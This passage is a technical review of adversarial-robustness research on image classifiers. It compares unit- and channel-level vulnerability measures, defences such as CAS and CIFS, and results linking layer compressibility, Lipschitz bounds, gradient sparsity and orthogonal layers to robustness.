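Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) use nearly the same measure in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, where they call it "vulnerability" and average it over the hidden layers. Their defence combines a penalty on this average with a mask that switches off entire units. Each unit has a probability of staying on, which training adjusts to lower the loss on attacked images while keeping few units active.

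On CIFAR-10, the full defence switched off about 77% of the units in a VGG-16. Robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 rose from 49.9% for adversarial training to 56.2%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 87.5% to 88.2%. The authors attribute the gain to lower vulnerability, but their own figures for other networks don't fit this well:

| Training | Vulnerability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
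| Ordinary | 0.077 | 13.8% |
| Pruning, no attacked images | 0.037 | 14.3% |
| Adversarial | 0.050 | 49.9% |
| Adversarial, with the penalty | 0.024 | 51.5% |
| Adversarial, with pruning | 0.022 | 55.6% |
| Adversarial, with random weights (a Bayesian network) | 0.267 | 51.9% |

Pruning without attacked images gave a lower vulnerability than adversarial training, but the network was far less robust. The Bayesian network had more than five times the vulnerability of the ordinary adversarially trained one, but was slightly more robust. One reason for this mismatch is that the vulnerability measure depends on the scale of a layer's outputs. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's answers the same, but doubles the change an attack causes in every unit of the earlier layer.

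The pruning results are also weak evidence of where an attack acts. The mask minimises the loss on attacked images and does not select units by vulnerability, so the units it removes need not be the ones the attack changed most. The attack may also have been rather weak. The ordinarily trained network still classified 13.8% of attacked images correctly, and 13.7% after 1,000 attack steps. With almost the same budget and only ten steps, Zhang and colleagues brought an undefended VGG-16 down to 0.1%.

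### Units that could flip the decision

Instead of measuring how far an attack moves a unit, Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, ask how far the unit would have to move to change the answer if all the others stayed the same. For the last hidden layer, this has a simple formula. Write $s_y$ for the score of the correct class, $s_c$ for the score of another class, and $w_{i,y}$ and $w_{i,c}$ for the weights of unit $i$ in the two scores. The required change is

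$$\Delta_i = \frac{s_y-s_c}{w_{i,c}-w_{i,y}}.$$

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is how much the margin falls when the unit's output rises by 1. A unit is sensitive if $|\Delta_i|$ is small.

In the four-unit example from the first section, the margin was 0.7. Unit C would have to change by 0.35 to flip the decision alone, unit A by 0.58, unit D by 1.4 and unit B by 7. So C is the most sensitive unit and B the least. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, B is the most sensitive, because the attack changed it the most, and A is the least. The attack changed C by only 0.3, which would not have flipped the decision without the other units.

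Suri and Evans turned their measure into an attack:

1. Pick the unit with the smallest required change for the image.
2. Calculate the output the network would give if this unit alone changed by that amount.
3. Use gradient descent to find an image within the budget for which the network's output is as close as possible to the calculated one.

An attacker can repeat this for several units separately and stop when one attempt works. The following success rates are for VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

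| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | One unit | 16 units, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 99.9% | 34.1% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial | 78.3% | 50.7% | 15.7% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary, with a sensitivity penalty | 92.9% | 49.5% | 27.4% | 66.9% |

On ImageNet, with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and half the budget, a single unit was enough for a success rate of 98.1%.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that attacks can work through one unit, and the attack's name is misleading. The third step compares only the network's final output, so the other units can also change, and the attacker may reach the desired output mostly through them. Suri and Evans observe that about 100 of the 512 units hardly vary across the whole dataset and are unlikely ever to change by the required amount. Attacks aimed at these units still found adversarial images, which suggests that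 they worked through other units. Suri and Evans do not report how much each unit changed in the successful attacks, which would settle the question.

### A penalty that spreads the decision

The sensitivity penalty in the last row of the table makes the network a spreading defence. It penalises the largest differences between a unit's weight for the correct class and its weights for other classes. A second term penalises the largest contributions of single units to the margin, relative to the layer's total output. Training therefore favours networks in which no unit dominates the decision.

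Measured by the best attack in each row, the penalised network is clearly weaker than the adversarially trained one. It resists about as many PGD attacks and loses almost no clean accuracy, but aiming at 16 units in turn raises the attacker's success rate from 49.5% to 66.9%. PGD had 100 steps and 20 restarts and was free to raise the loss in any way, so it should have found most of these adversarial images too. Because it missed so many, the results suggest that the penalty made the gradients less useful without making the network equally robust. Suri and Evans also report that adversarial images made for an ordinary network often fooled the penalised one, a result they call peculiar.

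The original aim was to remove the sensitive units altogether, but removing the most sensitive fifth lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3. Removing almost half the units, starting with the least sensitive, made hardly any difference. So the network's decisions do depend on only part of the layer, but clean accuracy depends on the same part.

### Attacks that activate more channels

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, measured how active channels are rather than how much they change. They averaged each of the 512 channels in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 over its positions, and compared CIFAR-10 images with their PGD versions. They counted a channel as active if its value was above 1% of the largest value in the layer.

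On an ordinarily trained network, attacked images produced higher activations than clean images and spread them more uniformly across channels. Channels that were rarely active for clean images of a class became active more often, and the usually active ones became active less often. Adversarial training mostly removed the difference in activation strength, but many of the rarely used channels still responded to attacked images. A similar pattern appeared for dog photographs in ImageNet with the much larger ResNet-152.

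The defence, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), inserts a small linear classifier after a late layer, with one weight per channel for each class. During training, the network multiplies each channel by its weight for the correct class. After training, when the correct class is unknown, the network uses the weights for the class that the small classifier predicts. This reduces the activations of channels that matter little for that class.

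Adding CAS to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 46.5% to 48.9% under 20-step PGD, and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 86.8%. Under AutoAttack, the gain was 0.8 points at the best stage of training (from 46.6% to 47.4%) and 2.8 points at the end. Combined with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, CAS scored 67.2% under a PGD version of the C&W attack, which tries to close the margin directly. It scored only 48.4% under AutoAttack, so C&W was not a good test of this network.

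Bai and colleagues aimed their PGD and C&W attacks at the final output and the inserted classifier together, in fixed proportions. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, later varied the proportions. They trained their own CAS network, with the small classifier after each of two late layers, and used PGD with 20 steps:

| Target of the attack | Robust accuracy of CAS |
|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.5% |
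| Both, equal weight | 52.9% |
| Both, double weight on the inserted classifiers | 49.8% |
| One inserted classifier only | 45.3% |

The first figure is higher than the network's 86.7% accuracy on clean images, so attacking the final output made the network more accurate. This is probably because the choice of channel weights jumps from one class to another, and the attacker can't tell from the gradient of the final loss how to trigger the jump. Attacking one inserted classifier directly avoids this problem, and CAS then does worse than plain adversarial training, which scored 46.6% in the same comparison.

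Yan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their CAS network differed from the original. When Bai and colleagues attacked only their inserted classifier, its own predictions were right for 48.0% of images, compared with 46.5% for plain adversarial training. The two groups therefore disagree about whether CAS slightly helps or slightly hurts, but both results leave little of the large gains.

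### Channels that count against the correct class

In Yan and colleagues' own measure, a channel is positively relevant to a class if raising its activation raises the class's score, and negatively relevant if raising it lowers the score. In the last hidden layer, a channel's relevance is its weight in that score.

In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, clean images mostly activated positively relevant channels, while PGD images amplified negatively relevant ones. This is partly unavoidable, because the score is a sum of activations times weights, and an attacker can lower it only by raising channels with negative weights or lowering channels with positive ones. The number of channels involved is more informative. Even after adversarial training, roughly 150 of the 512 channels were negatively relevant and much more active on attacked images than on clean ones. These are averages over many images,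 but they don't suggest that attacks act through only a handful of channels.

CIFS (channel-wise importance-based feature selection) also inserts small classifiers into late layers. These classifiers make a provisional prediction, and CIFS calculates each channel's relevance, which is how it affects the scores of the two most likely classes. It uses two classes because the correct class is often second when an attack succeeds. A function then turns each relevance into a positive multiplier for that channel, with negative relevances mapped close to zero.

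The researchers tried several functions. A sigmoid, which mainly switches off the negatively relevant channels, raised robust accuracy under PGD with 20 steps from 46.6% to 49.9%. A softmax, which gives most of the weight to a few highly relevant channels, raised it to 51.2%. With softmax, most channels hardly affected the decision. The network that concentrated its decision most strongly was therefore the most robust, the opposite of what one would expect if spreading improved robustness.

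Yan and colleagues tested CIFS with adaptive attacks. For each type of attack, they tried several ways of dividing the effort between the final output and the inserted classifiers, and reported the lowest accuracy. Under PGD with 100 steps, CIFS had an accuracy of 48.7%, compared with 44.7% for ordinary adversarial training. Under two of the attacks in AutoAttack, it had 46.2%, compared with 44.0%.

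But these figures are from the end of training, when the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network has often fallen from its peak. At the best stage of training, the ResNet-18 reached 49.8% with CIFS and 49.5% without it. A larger network did worse with CIFS, reaching 52.0% compared with 54.2% without it. So on CIFAR-10, CIFS mainly prevented the late decline, and a defender could get almost the same benefit by stopping training earlier. Adding CIFS to TRADES lowered robust accuracy from 48.8% to 43.7%.

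*Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) makes a finer measurement, at individual positions within a channel. It reports that an attack changes only some of these positions, and proposes rescaling each one separately. The method reportedly reaches 82.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the C&W attack, compared with 75.28% for the best model in Bunzel's collection under the stronger AutoAttack. The 82.35% figure needs confirmation from an attack aimed at the rescaling step, because CAS scored 88.5% under a C&W attack on its final output but 44.2% under one on its inserted classifier.

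### Do the findings conflict?

An attack can make activations more uniform while changing only one unit. Suppose four channels have activations of 8, 2, 2 and 2 on a clean image, and the attack lowers the first to 3. The first channel's share of the total activation falls from 57% to 33%, so the activations are more uniform. The uniform activations that Bai and colleagues found are therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a few units change the most.

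Averaging over images can also make attacks look more evenly spread across channels than they are. Bai and colleagues counted active channels over many images of one class. If the attack pushes some of these images towards "dog" and others towards "ship", each image may activate only a few unusual channels, but different images may activate different ones, so the count over all images shows many channels becoming active. To tell whether individual attacks are concentrated, one would have to calculate a share or the effective support for each image before averaging.

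The results show that attacks change some units more than others and that some units influence the decision more than others. But these are often different units (the correlation is a loose 0.43), and many small effects can add up to a wrong answer. It remains unproven that an attack works mainly through a few units.

### Targeting or general responsiveness?

A unit that changes far more than its neighbours may simply have larger weights, as the fragile kernels may. Random noise can help to tell whether the attack targets it. In the four-unit example, noise of the same size as the attack moves each input up or down by 0.1 with equal probability:

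| Unit | Size of weights | Change under attack | Average change under noise | Attack divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| D | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Unit B changes twice as much as unit D under both attack and noise because its weights are exactly twice as large, so this difference is not specific to the attack. Unit A responds most to noise but hardly changes under attack.

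In a real network, random noise moves most units far less than an attack does, so it is more useful to compare units with one another than to compare total amounts of change. A good control would keep the shape of the perturbation, for instance by adding one image's adversarial perturbation to a different image. Comparing units with equally large weights would show whether anything besides weight size makes some of them change more.

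Zhang et al. came closest to running the noise control. Under PGD, the relative change in the sensitive units grew from layer to layer. Under Gaussian noise, it peaked in the third layer, dropped and then rose again. So attacks and noise spread differently through the layers of a network. But they don't say whether the noise was as large as the attack, and their per-layer averages cannot show whether the same units stand out in both cases. They also compared sensitive units with randomly chosen ones, but did not match the two groups by weight size. Madaan et al., Suri and Evans, Bai et al. and Yan et al. used neither control in their main experiments.

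## Why would uneven weights make a layer easier to attack?

There is also a mathematical argument for evening out a layer, which uses only the weights rather than measurements of single units. If two layers have the same total weight but one has most of it in a few rows or directions, an attacker who can choose the direction of the perturbation can push that layer's output further. This is easy to prove for a single layer. Whether it holds for a whole network depends on how the layers combine, and whether it holds for the input gradient depends on the attacker's budget.

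### The worst case for one layer

The operator norm of a weight matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which it can enlarge any input $a$:

$$\|W\|_p = \max_{a\neq 0}\frac{\|Wa\|_p}{\|a\|_p}.$$

The most a layer's weights can amplify a perturbation, measured in L2, is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. In L-infinity, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Each row holds the weights into one unit, and the attacker can move every input in whichever direction raises that unit's output.

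A fair comparison keeps the total amount of weight fixed. The usual measure is the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. These two layers both have a Frobenius norm of 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.414 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.414 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The uneven layer has an operator norm of 2 and the even layer has one of 1.414, in both L2 and L-infinity. With an L2 budget of 0.1, an attacker can move the uneven layer's output by 0.2 and the even layer's by 0.14. The gap grows with the size of the layer. For $h$ singular values, the L2 operator norm lies between $\|W\|_F/\sqrt{h}$, when all of them are equal, and $\|W\|_F$, when only one is non-zero. With 400 singular values, the most uneven layer can enlarge a perturbation 20 times as much as the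 most even one.

Unevenness helps only an attacker who can choose the direction of the perturbation. Averaged over all directions, a layer multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by $\|W\|_F^2/h$, which is 2 for both layers above, so both amplify random noise equally on average.

However, the comparison leaves out how the layer affects the images themselves. If the classes also differ mainly along the enlarged direction, the layer enlarges that difference by the same factor as the perturbation, and the attacker gains no relative advantage. Uneven weights make the layer easier to attack when they enlarge the perturbation more than the differences needed to tell the classes apart.

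### Measuring how uneven a layer is

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of whether networks that are easy to compress are also easy to attack. A network can be compressed by removing whole units, which is a form of pruning, or by replacing a weight matrix with one that has fewer non-zero singular values. Both methods work best when a few rows or singular values are much larger than the rest, so a compressible layer is an uneven one.

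A list of numbers is called compressible if keeping its $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero loses only a small share $\eta$ of the total. A layer has row compressibility if its row sums of absolute weights meet this definition, and spectral compressibility if its singular values do.

A second number, $\beta$, measures how uneven the largest entries are. It is defined so that the $k$-th largest entry equals $1-\beta$ times the largest. The paper's name for $\beta$ is "spread", but a high value means that the largest entries are *uneven*, so a spreading defence would lower it. For example, with $k=2$, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both lose 2/14 of their total when only the two largest entries are kept, but $\beta$ is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second.

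For singular values, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\eta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F.$$

Each of the $k$ largest singular values is at least $1-\beta$ times the largest one, $\|W\|_2$, so their sum is at least $k(1-\beta)\|W\|_2$. By definition, they also make up a share $1-\eta$ of the sum of all singular values, which is at most $\sqrt{h}\,\|W\|_F$. Combining these two bounds and rearranging proves the formula.

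The bound rises when the dominant terms hold more of the total (small $\eta$), when there are fewer of them (small $k$) and when they are uneven (large $\beta$). The Frobenius norm accounts for the overall scale of the weights. The formula is meant to separate scale from unevenness, since multiplying all the weights by ten changes the operator norm but not the compressibility.

A rising upper bound does not prove that the operator norm rises. With $k=1$, the formula gives exactly 1.414 for the even layer above but 2.83 for the uneven one, whose true norm is 2. So part of the increase comes from the bound getting looser. The appendix of the paper closes this gap with a lower bound,

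$$\|W\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-h\eta^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F,$$

which is exact for both layers if $k$ is the number of non-zero singular values. It shows that strong concentration forces the operator norm up. For mild concentration it is no use: with 400 singular values, it is above zero only if less than 5% of their sum lies outside the top $k$.

The version for rows and L-infinity has an extra term:

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\eta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r}+h\eta_r}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F.$$

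Here $\eta$, $\beta$ and $k$ describe the row sums, $k_r$ is the number of large weights within each row, and $\eta_r$ is the share of a row's L2 length outside those weights. The bound rises when a few rows dominate, but falls when each row has only a few large weights. This difference will matter for the choice of the attacker's norm.

### From one layer to the network

The Lipschitz constant extends the operator norm to a whole network. It is the smallest number $K$ such that the distance between two outputs is never more than $K$ times the distance between their inputs. For a single linear layer, it equals the operator norm. A ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the layers' operator norms is an upper bound on the network's constant. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for very simple networks.

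The product can be far too high. If the uneven layer from above feeds into a copy of itself, a perturbation along the first input grows by a factor of 4. But if it feeds into a layer that responds only to the second input,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

nothing gets through at all. The product of the norms is 4 in both cases. Two of the even layers in a row always give a factor of 2. Uneven layers can therefore be better or worse than even ones, depending on whether their strong directions line up.

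To account for this, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layer bounds by an alignment factor of at most 1 for neighbouring layers. It measures how strongly the dominant output directions of one layer feed into the dominant input directions of the next, under the worst possible pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. The result, $\hat L$, bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before the final layer. For a classifier with two classes and the logistic loss, this leads to

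$$\text{average loss under attack} \;\le\; \text{average clean loss} + \epsilon\,\hat L\,\|c\|,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget and $c$ holds the weights of the final layer, measured in L2 for an L2 attack and in L1 for an L-infinity attack. The last step works because the logistic loss never rises by more than the score of the correct class falls.

They checked this bound on MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. The networks had two hidden layers of 300 units, and they made the networks more or less compressible by limiting the number of non-zero singular values. The bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the actual increase in loss but was about ten times too large, so it ranks these networks well but does not predict how much an attack will increase their loss. The correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the networks were designed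 to differ only in the number of non-zero singular values, and any quantity that rises steadily as that number falls would have done well. The alignment factor showed no consistent trend.

A low norm in one layer doesn't guarantee robustness. Dividing a ReLU layer's weights and biases by a positive factor and multiplying the next layer's weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, so training can undo the reduction in the next layer. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is also a poor guide to robustness without the margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up. Doubling all the final scores doubles both the Lipschitz constant and every margin, but doesn't change the network's answer to any input, attacked or not. A defence that evens out one layer therefore has to keep the other layers from compensating.

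### Training networks to be uneven

The experiments are better evidence than the bounds. Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST, penalising the sum of the layer's singular values to push the small ones towards zero. They reset the layer's Frobenius norm after every training step, so the penalty could change only how the weight was distributed. A stronger penalty made the network easier to compress, but its robust accuracy fell sharply.

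The attacks also changed as the theory suggests. With a stronger penalty, the perturbations lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions and grew larger relative to the image in the hidden layer. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, attacks on 100 images used all of the first 20 singular directions in a network trained without the penalty, but only a few strong ones in a network trained with it. In one example, PGD settled on such a direction by its sixth step, while a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from random queries took about 200 steps.

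This result supports part of the idea behind spreading defences, since attacks do concentrate when a layer is very uneven. But it weakens the case that ordinary networks have this problem, because attacks on the ordinary network, which had no penalty, were not confined to a few directions.

The researchers found the same decline in robustness in larger networks. Their main attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For networks trained on clean images, they used a quarter of the usual budgets (2/255 in L-infinity and 0.125 in L2) because the full budgets left almost no accuracy to compare. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they penalised the row norms in a way that ignores their overall scale. Robust accuracy rose slightly at first and then fell. FGSM, AutoAttack and two other attacks, one of them black-box, showed the same pattern, so the result does not depend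 on AutoPGD.

They also fine-tuned two vision transformers: a standard one (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The accuracies were as follows:

| Strength of the row penalty | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
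| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are more convincing than the ViT results because Swin's clean accuracy hardly changed, while the ViT's fell by nine points. The drop in Swin's accuracy under attack, from 38.4% to 8.3%, is therefore not just a sign of a worse classifier.

Fine-tuning with such a penalty also weakened CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers fine-tuned it on captioned photographs, then had it classify ImageNet pictures without training on the ImageNet classes. In another test, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze it and trained a new final layer for CIFAR-10. The more uneven the frozen layers were, the less robust the new classifier was.

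Adversarial training made a ResNet-18 more robust overall, but its robustness still fell as the rows became more uneven. Attacked images made up half of each training batch, and the test used the full attack budgets.

Nearly all of these experiments make an ordinary network less even, whereas a spreading defence has to make one more even. The harm from reducing evenness doesn't show that increasing it would help much. In the table, the weakest penalties lowered accuracy by only a few points, which suggests that small differences in evenness matter little near an ordinary network's level. Ordinary networks are also far from robust. A ViT trained on CIFAR-10 without attacked images kept 11.1% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and 0% at 8/255, so much of its weakness must come from something other than an added penalty.

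### Perturbations that work on many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools the network on many images. Barsbey and colleagues expected uneven layers to make such perturbations easier to find, because a layer's dominant directions are the same for every image. Large weights alone should not have this effect.

One experiment compared two series of fully connected networks. In the first, the Frobenius norms were held fixed while the row penalty was increased. In the second, there was no penalty, and the norms were held at increasingly high values. Both series became more vulnerable to ordinary attacks, but only the first series, whose weights were uneven, also became more vulnerable to universal ones. A ResNet-18 showed the same pattern.

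This is some of the best evidence that unevenness has an effect separate from scale. The reverse test also supports this, since networks trained against universal perturbations had a much lower $\beta$, and so more even dominant terms, than networks trained against ordinary FGSM images. Both tests used a fairly simple universal attack based on FGSM.

### Evening out the largest filters

One experiment by Barsbey and colleagues comes close to a spreading defence. During training, they penalised the variance among the norms of the largest 5% of kernels in each layer, which lowers $\beta$ without making the layer harder to compress. They combined this with a new pruning rule that removes the same share $\eta$ of each layer's total norm, rather than the same fraction of its kernels.

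With both changes, the pruned networks kept more of their clean and robust accuracy. The researchers show this gain only in a plot and describe it only for the two changes together, so it is hard to tell how much the variance penalty contributed. The result also covers only pruned networks, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would make an intact network more robust, as a spreading defence would need to do. Penalising the alignment between layers also improved the robustness of compressible networks. This fits the two-layer example above, where an uneven layer did no harm as long as the next layer was insensitive to its strong direction.

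Other methods act on the weights more directly, by making layers orthogonal or by penalising the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value.

### A few directions through the whole network

Because layers can cancel or reinforce one another, it makes sense to look for sensitive directions in the network as a whole. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, do this for ReLU networks. For one particular input $z$ to a ReLU layer, the layer's output is the same as if it had removed a single direction:

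$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^{T})\,z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $v$ is the vector of length 1 that points along the negative part of $z$. For $z = (3, -4, -3)$, $v$ is $(0, -0.8, -0.6)$ and the result is $(3, 0, 0)$. The name of the method comes from the Householder reflection, $I - 2vv^{T}$, which turns $z$ into its absolute values.

Making this replacement in every layer and multiplying out splits the network into a linear map that is the same for all images and a correction that depends on the image. The correction responds to at most as many input directions as there are ReLU layers. Johnson and Rim suspect that attacks exploit these few directions. The directions can be computed from the weights and the layer outputs for the image, without an input gradient.

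The replacement is exact for the image itself but only approximate for images near it. A real ReLU layer blocks small changes in every inactive unit, while the formula blocks only one combination of those changes. So a test is needed to show whether the directions matter to an attacker.

For a convolutional network on MNIST, the method gives 7 directions out of 784. AutoAttack, with an L2 budget of 10% of each image's length, succeeded on 28.01% of the images. When the researchers removed the part of each perturbation that lay in those 7 directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing 7 random directions instead lowered it only to 25.42%.

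Removing the seven directions from a perturbation also shortens it, which alone could make the attack fail. AutoAttack succeeded on only 11.08% of the images when its budget was 7.5% instead of 10%. But removing seven directions would shorten a perturbation by a quarter only if they contained about 44% of its squared length, and an even share would be less than 1%. Under either explanation, the seven directions matter far more than their number suggests.

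These directions aren't enough for a good attack, though. Moving images along one direction at a time, by up to three times the budget, succeeded for 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. The directions also differ from image to image, and they depend on all the layers combined, so evening out the first layer would not necessarily remove them.

Johnson and Rim turned the correction into a defence by penalising changes in the network's answer along the output directions that belong to it. Each epoch took about as much computation as adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 15% of the image's length, accuracy was 17.54% without a defence, 60.33% with the penalty and 76.03% with 40-step adversarial training. They emphasise that the penalty matches adversarial training for perturbations up to about 2%, but the undefended network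 still scored 98.63% at 2%, so neither defence could improve accuracy much. All the results are for MNIST.

### When an even gradient helps the attacker

So far, evenness has only been good for the defender. For the input gradient this depends on the attacker's norm. Compare the gradients (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), which both have an L2 length of 2. By the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, an attacker with a small budget of 0.1 can raise the loss by about this much:

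| Attacker's budget | Gradient (2, 0, 0, 0) | Gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| L2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The even gradient doubles an L-infinity attacker's gain and halves an L1 attacker's. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the factor between the extremes is about 55 instead of 2. A defender who expects L-infinity attacks, the most common kind in this literature, should therefore prefer a gradient with a few large entries.

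Adversarial training seems to produce such gradients. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, work out the reason for models with a single layer of weights $w$. If the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and the ordinary loss is $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$ for some increasing function $g$, the loss under the best L-infinity attack is

$$g\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big).$$

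Training on attacked images thus adds a penalty on the L1 norm of the weights, which tends to push small weights to zero. Chalasani and colleagues identify these weights by the strength of their inputs, where strength is the average of an input's value times the label, after centring. If the weights of a group of inputs point the right way but the group's average strength is below $\epsilon$, a training step shrinks these weights on average, and faster the further the strength falls short. This result assumes that, within each class, the group varies independently of the other inputs. An attacker can shift such an input by more than it typically helps the classifier, so relying on it tends to do more harm than good under attack.

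Experiments used the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfectly even to 1 for highly concentrated, to measure how unevenly the inputs contribute to an answer. L-infinity adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point on each. An ordinary L1 penalty on the weights raised it by only 0.004 and 0.022, respectively. On two tabular datasets, where the models had a single layer, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. So in deep networks, having few large weights is not enough to make the contributions come from a few inputs.

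These contributions combine the gradient with the input values. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study the gradient itself, using networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. They prove that as the amount of data and the number of units grow and the attack budget shrinks, training picks from the most accurate classifiers one that balances low complexity against a small average gradient. The gradient is measured in the same norm as in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula, which is L1 for L-infinity attacks.

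Lunk and colleagues' measurements on deeper networks agree with this. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, L-infinity adversarial training lowered the L1 norm of the gradient and left more of its entries close to zero. They also used a sparsity measure that, like the effective support from the first section, depends on the ratio of the L1 to the L2 norm. This measure rose with the L-infinity training budget, but adversarial training with L2 attacks did not raise it. This would be expected if the attacker's norm determines how even the gradient should be. The results don't show how much of the robustness comes from the sparser gradient, because adversarial training also changes many other things.

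### Even between rows, uneven within them

The results on weights and on gradients fit together because they concern different kinds of evenness. For a single linear unit, the gradient of its output with respect to the input is its row of weights. An even gradient therefore corresponds to evenness *within* a row, while the results on compressibility concern evenness *between* rows or between singular values. A third layer with a Frobenius norm of 2 separates the two:

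| Layer | Singular values | Row sums of absolute weights | Operator norm, L2 | Operator norm, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $\begin{pmatrix} 1.414 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.414 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1.414, 1.414 | 1.414, 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1.414, 1.414 | 2, 2 | 1.414 | 2 |

The layer in the last row looks even because its units have weights of the same size and its singular values are equal. It is as good as the middle layer against an L2 attacker, but its worst case in L-infinity is as bad as that of the most uneven layer, because each unit depends equally on both inputs. With 400 inputs and 400 units, layers whose singular values are all 1 can have an L-infinity operator norm anywhere from 1 to 20.

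Barsbey and colleagues found the same split in trained networks when they added an L1 penalty on individual weights to networks they were also training to be uneven. The penalty made up for the harm that uneven rows caused under L-infinity attacks, but it did not help networks with uneven singular values under L2 attacks.

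## What other defences even out the sensitivity of a layer?

Pravin and co-authors cap the largest singular values of some kernels in one layer. Other defences make all the singular values of every layer equal, which follows more directly from the mathematics in the previous section. Others are meant to even out how much a network relies on each input value, or they penalise the sensitivity of hidden units, much like the channel reweighting and the single-neuron penalty described earlier. Some of these methods only lower the total sensitivity, without spreading it more evenly.

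### Layers with equal singular values

A square matrix is orthogonal if all its singular values are 1. It rotates or reflects its input without changing any length, so an attacker with an L2 budget cannot move the layer's output further by picking one direction over another. Cissé and co-authors made early use of this idea against adversarial attacks in Parseval networks (2017). *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as an attempt to control the Lipschitz constant of each layer and so of the whole network.

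One way to get nearly orthogonal layers is to add a penalty to the training loss, such as

$$\|W^{T}W - I\|_F,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero only if every singular value is 1. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, call such methods soft. They are flexible, but training can trade the penalty against accuracy, so they give no firm limit on the singular values.

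Hard methods build the layer so that it cannot be anything but orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, list several. One is the Cayley transform, which turns a matrix $A$ into

$$W = (I-A)^{-1}(I+A).$$

If $A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses all its signs, then $W$ is orthogonal. For example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

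Training can change the 0.5 to any other number, and the singular values of $W$ stay at 1.

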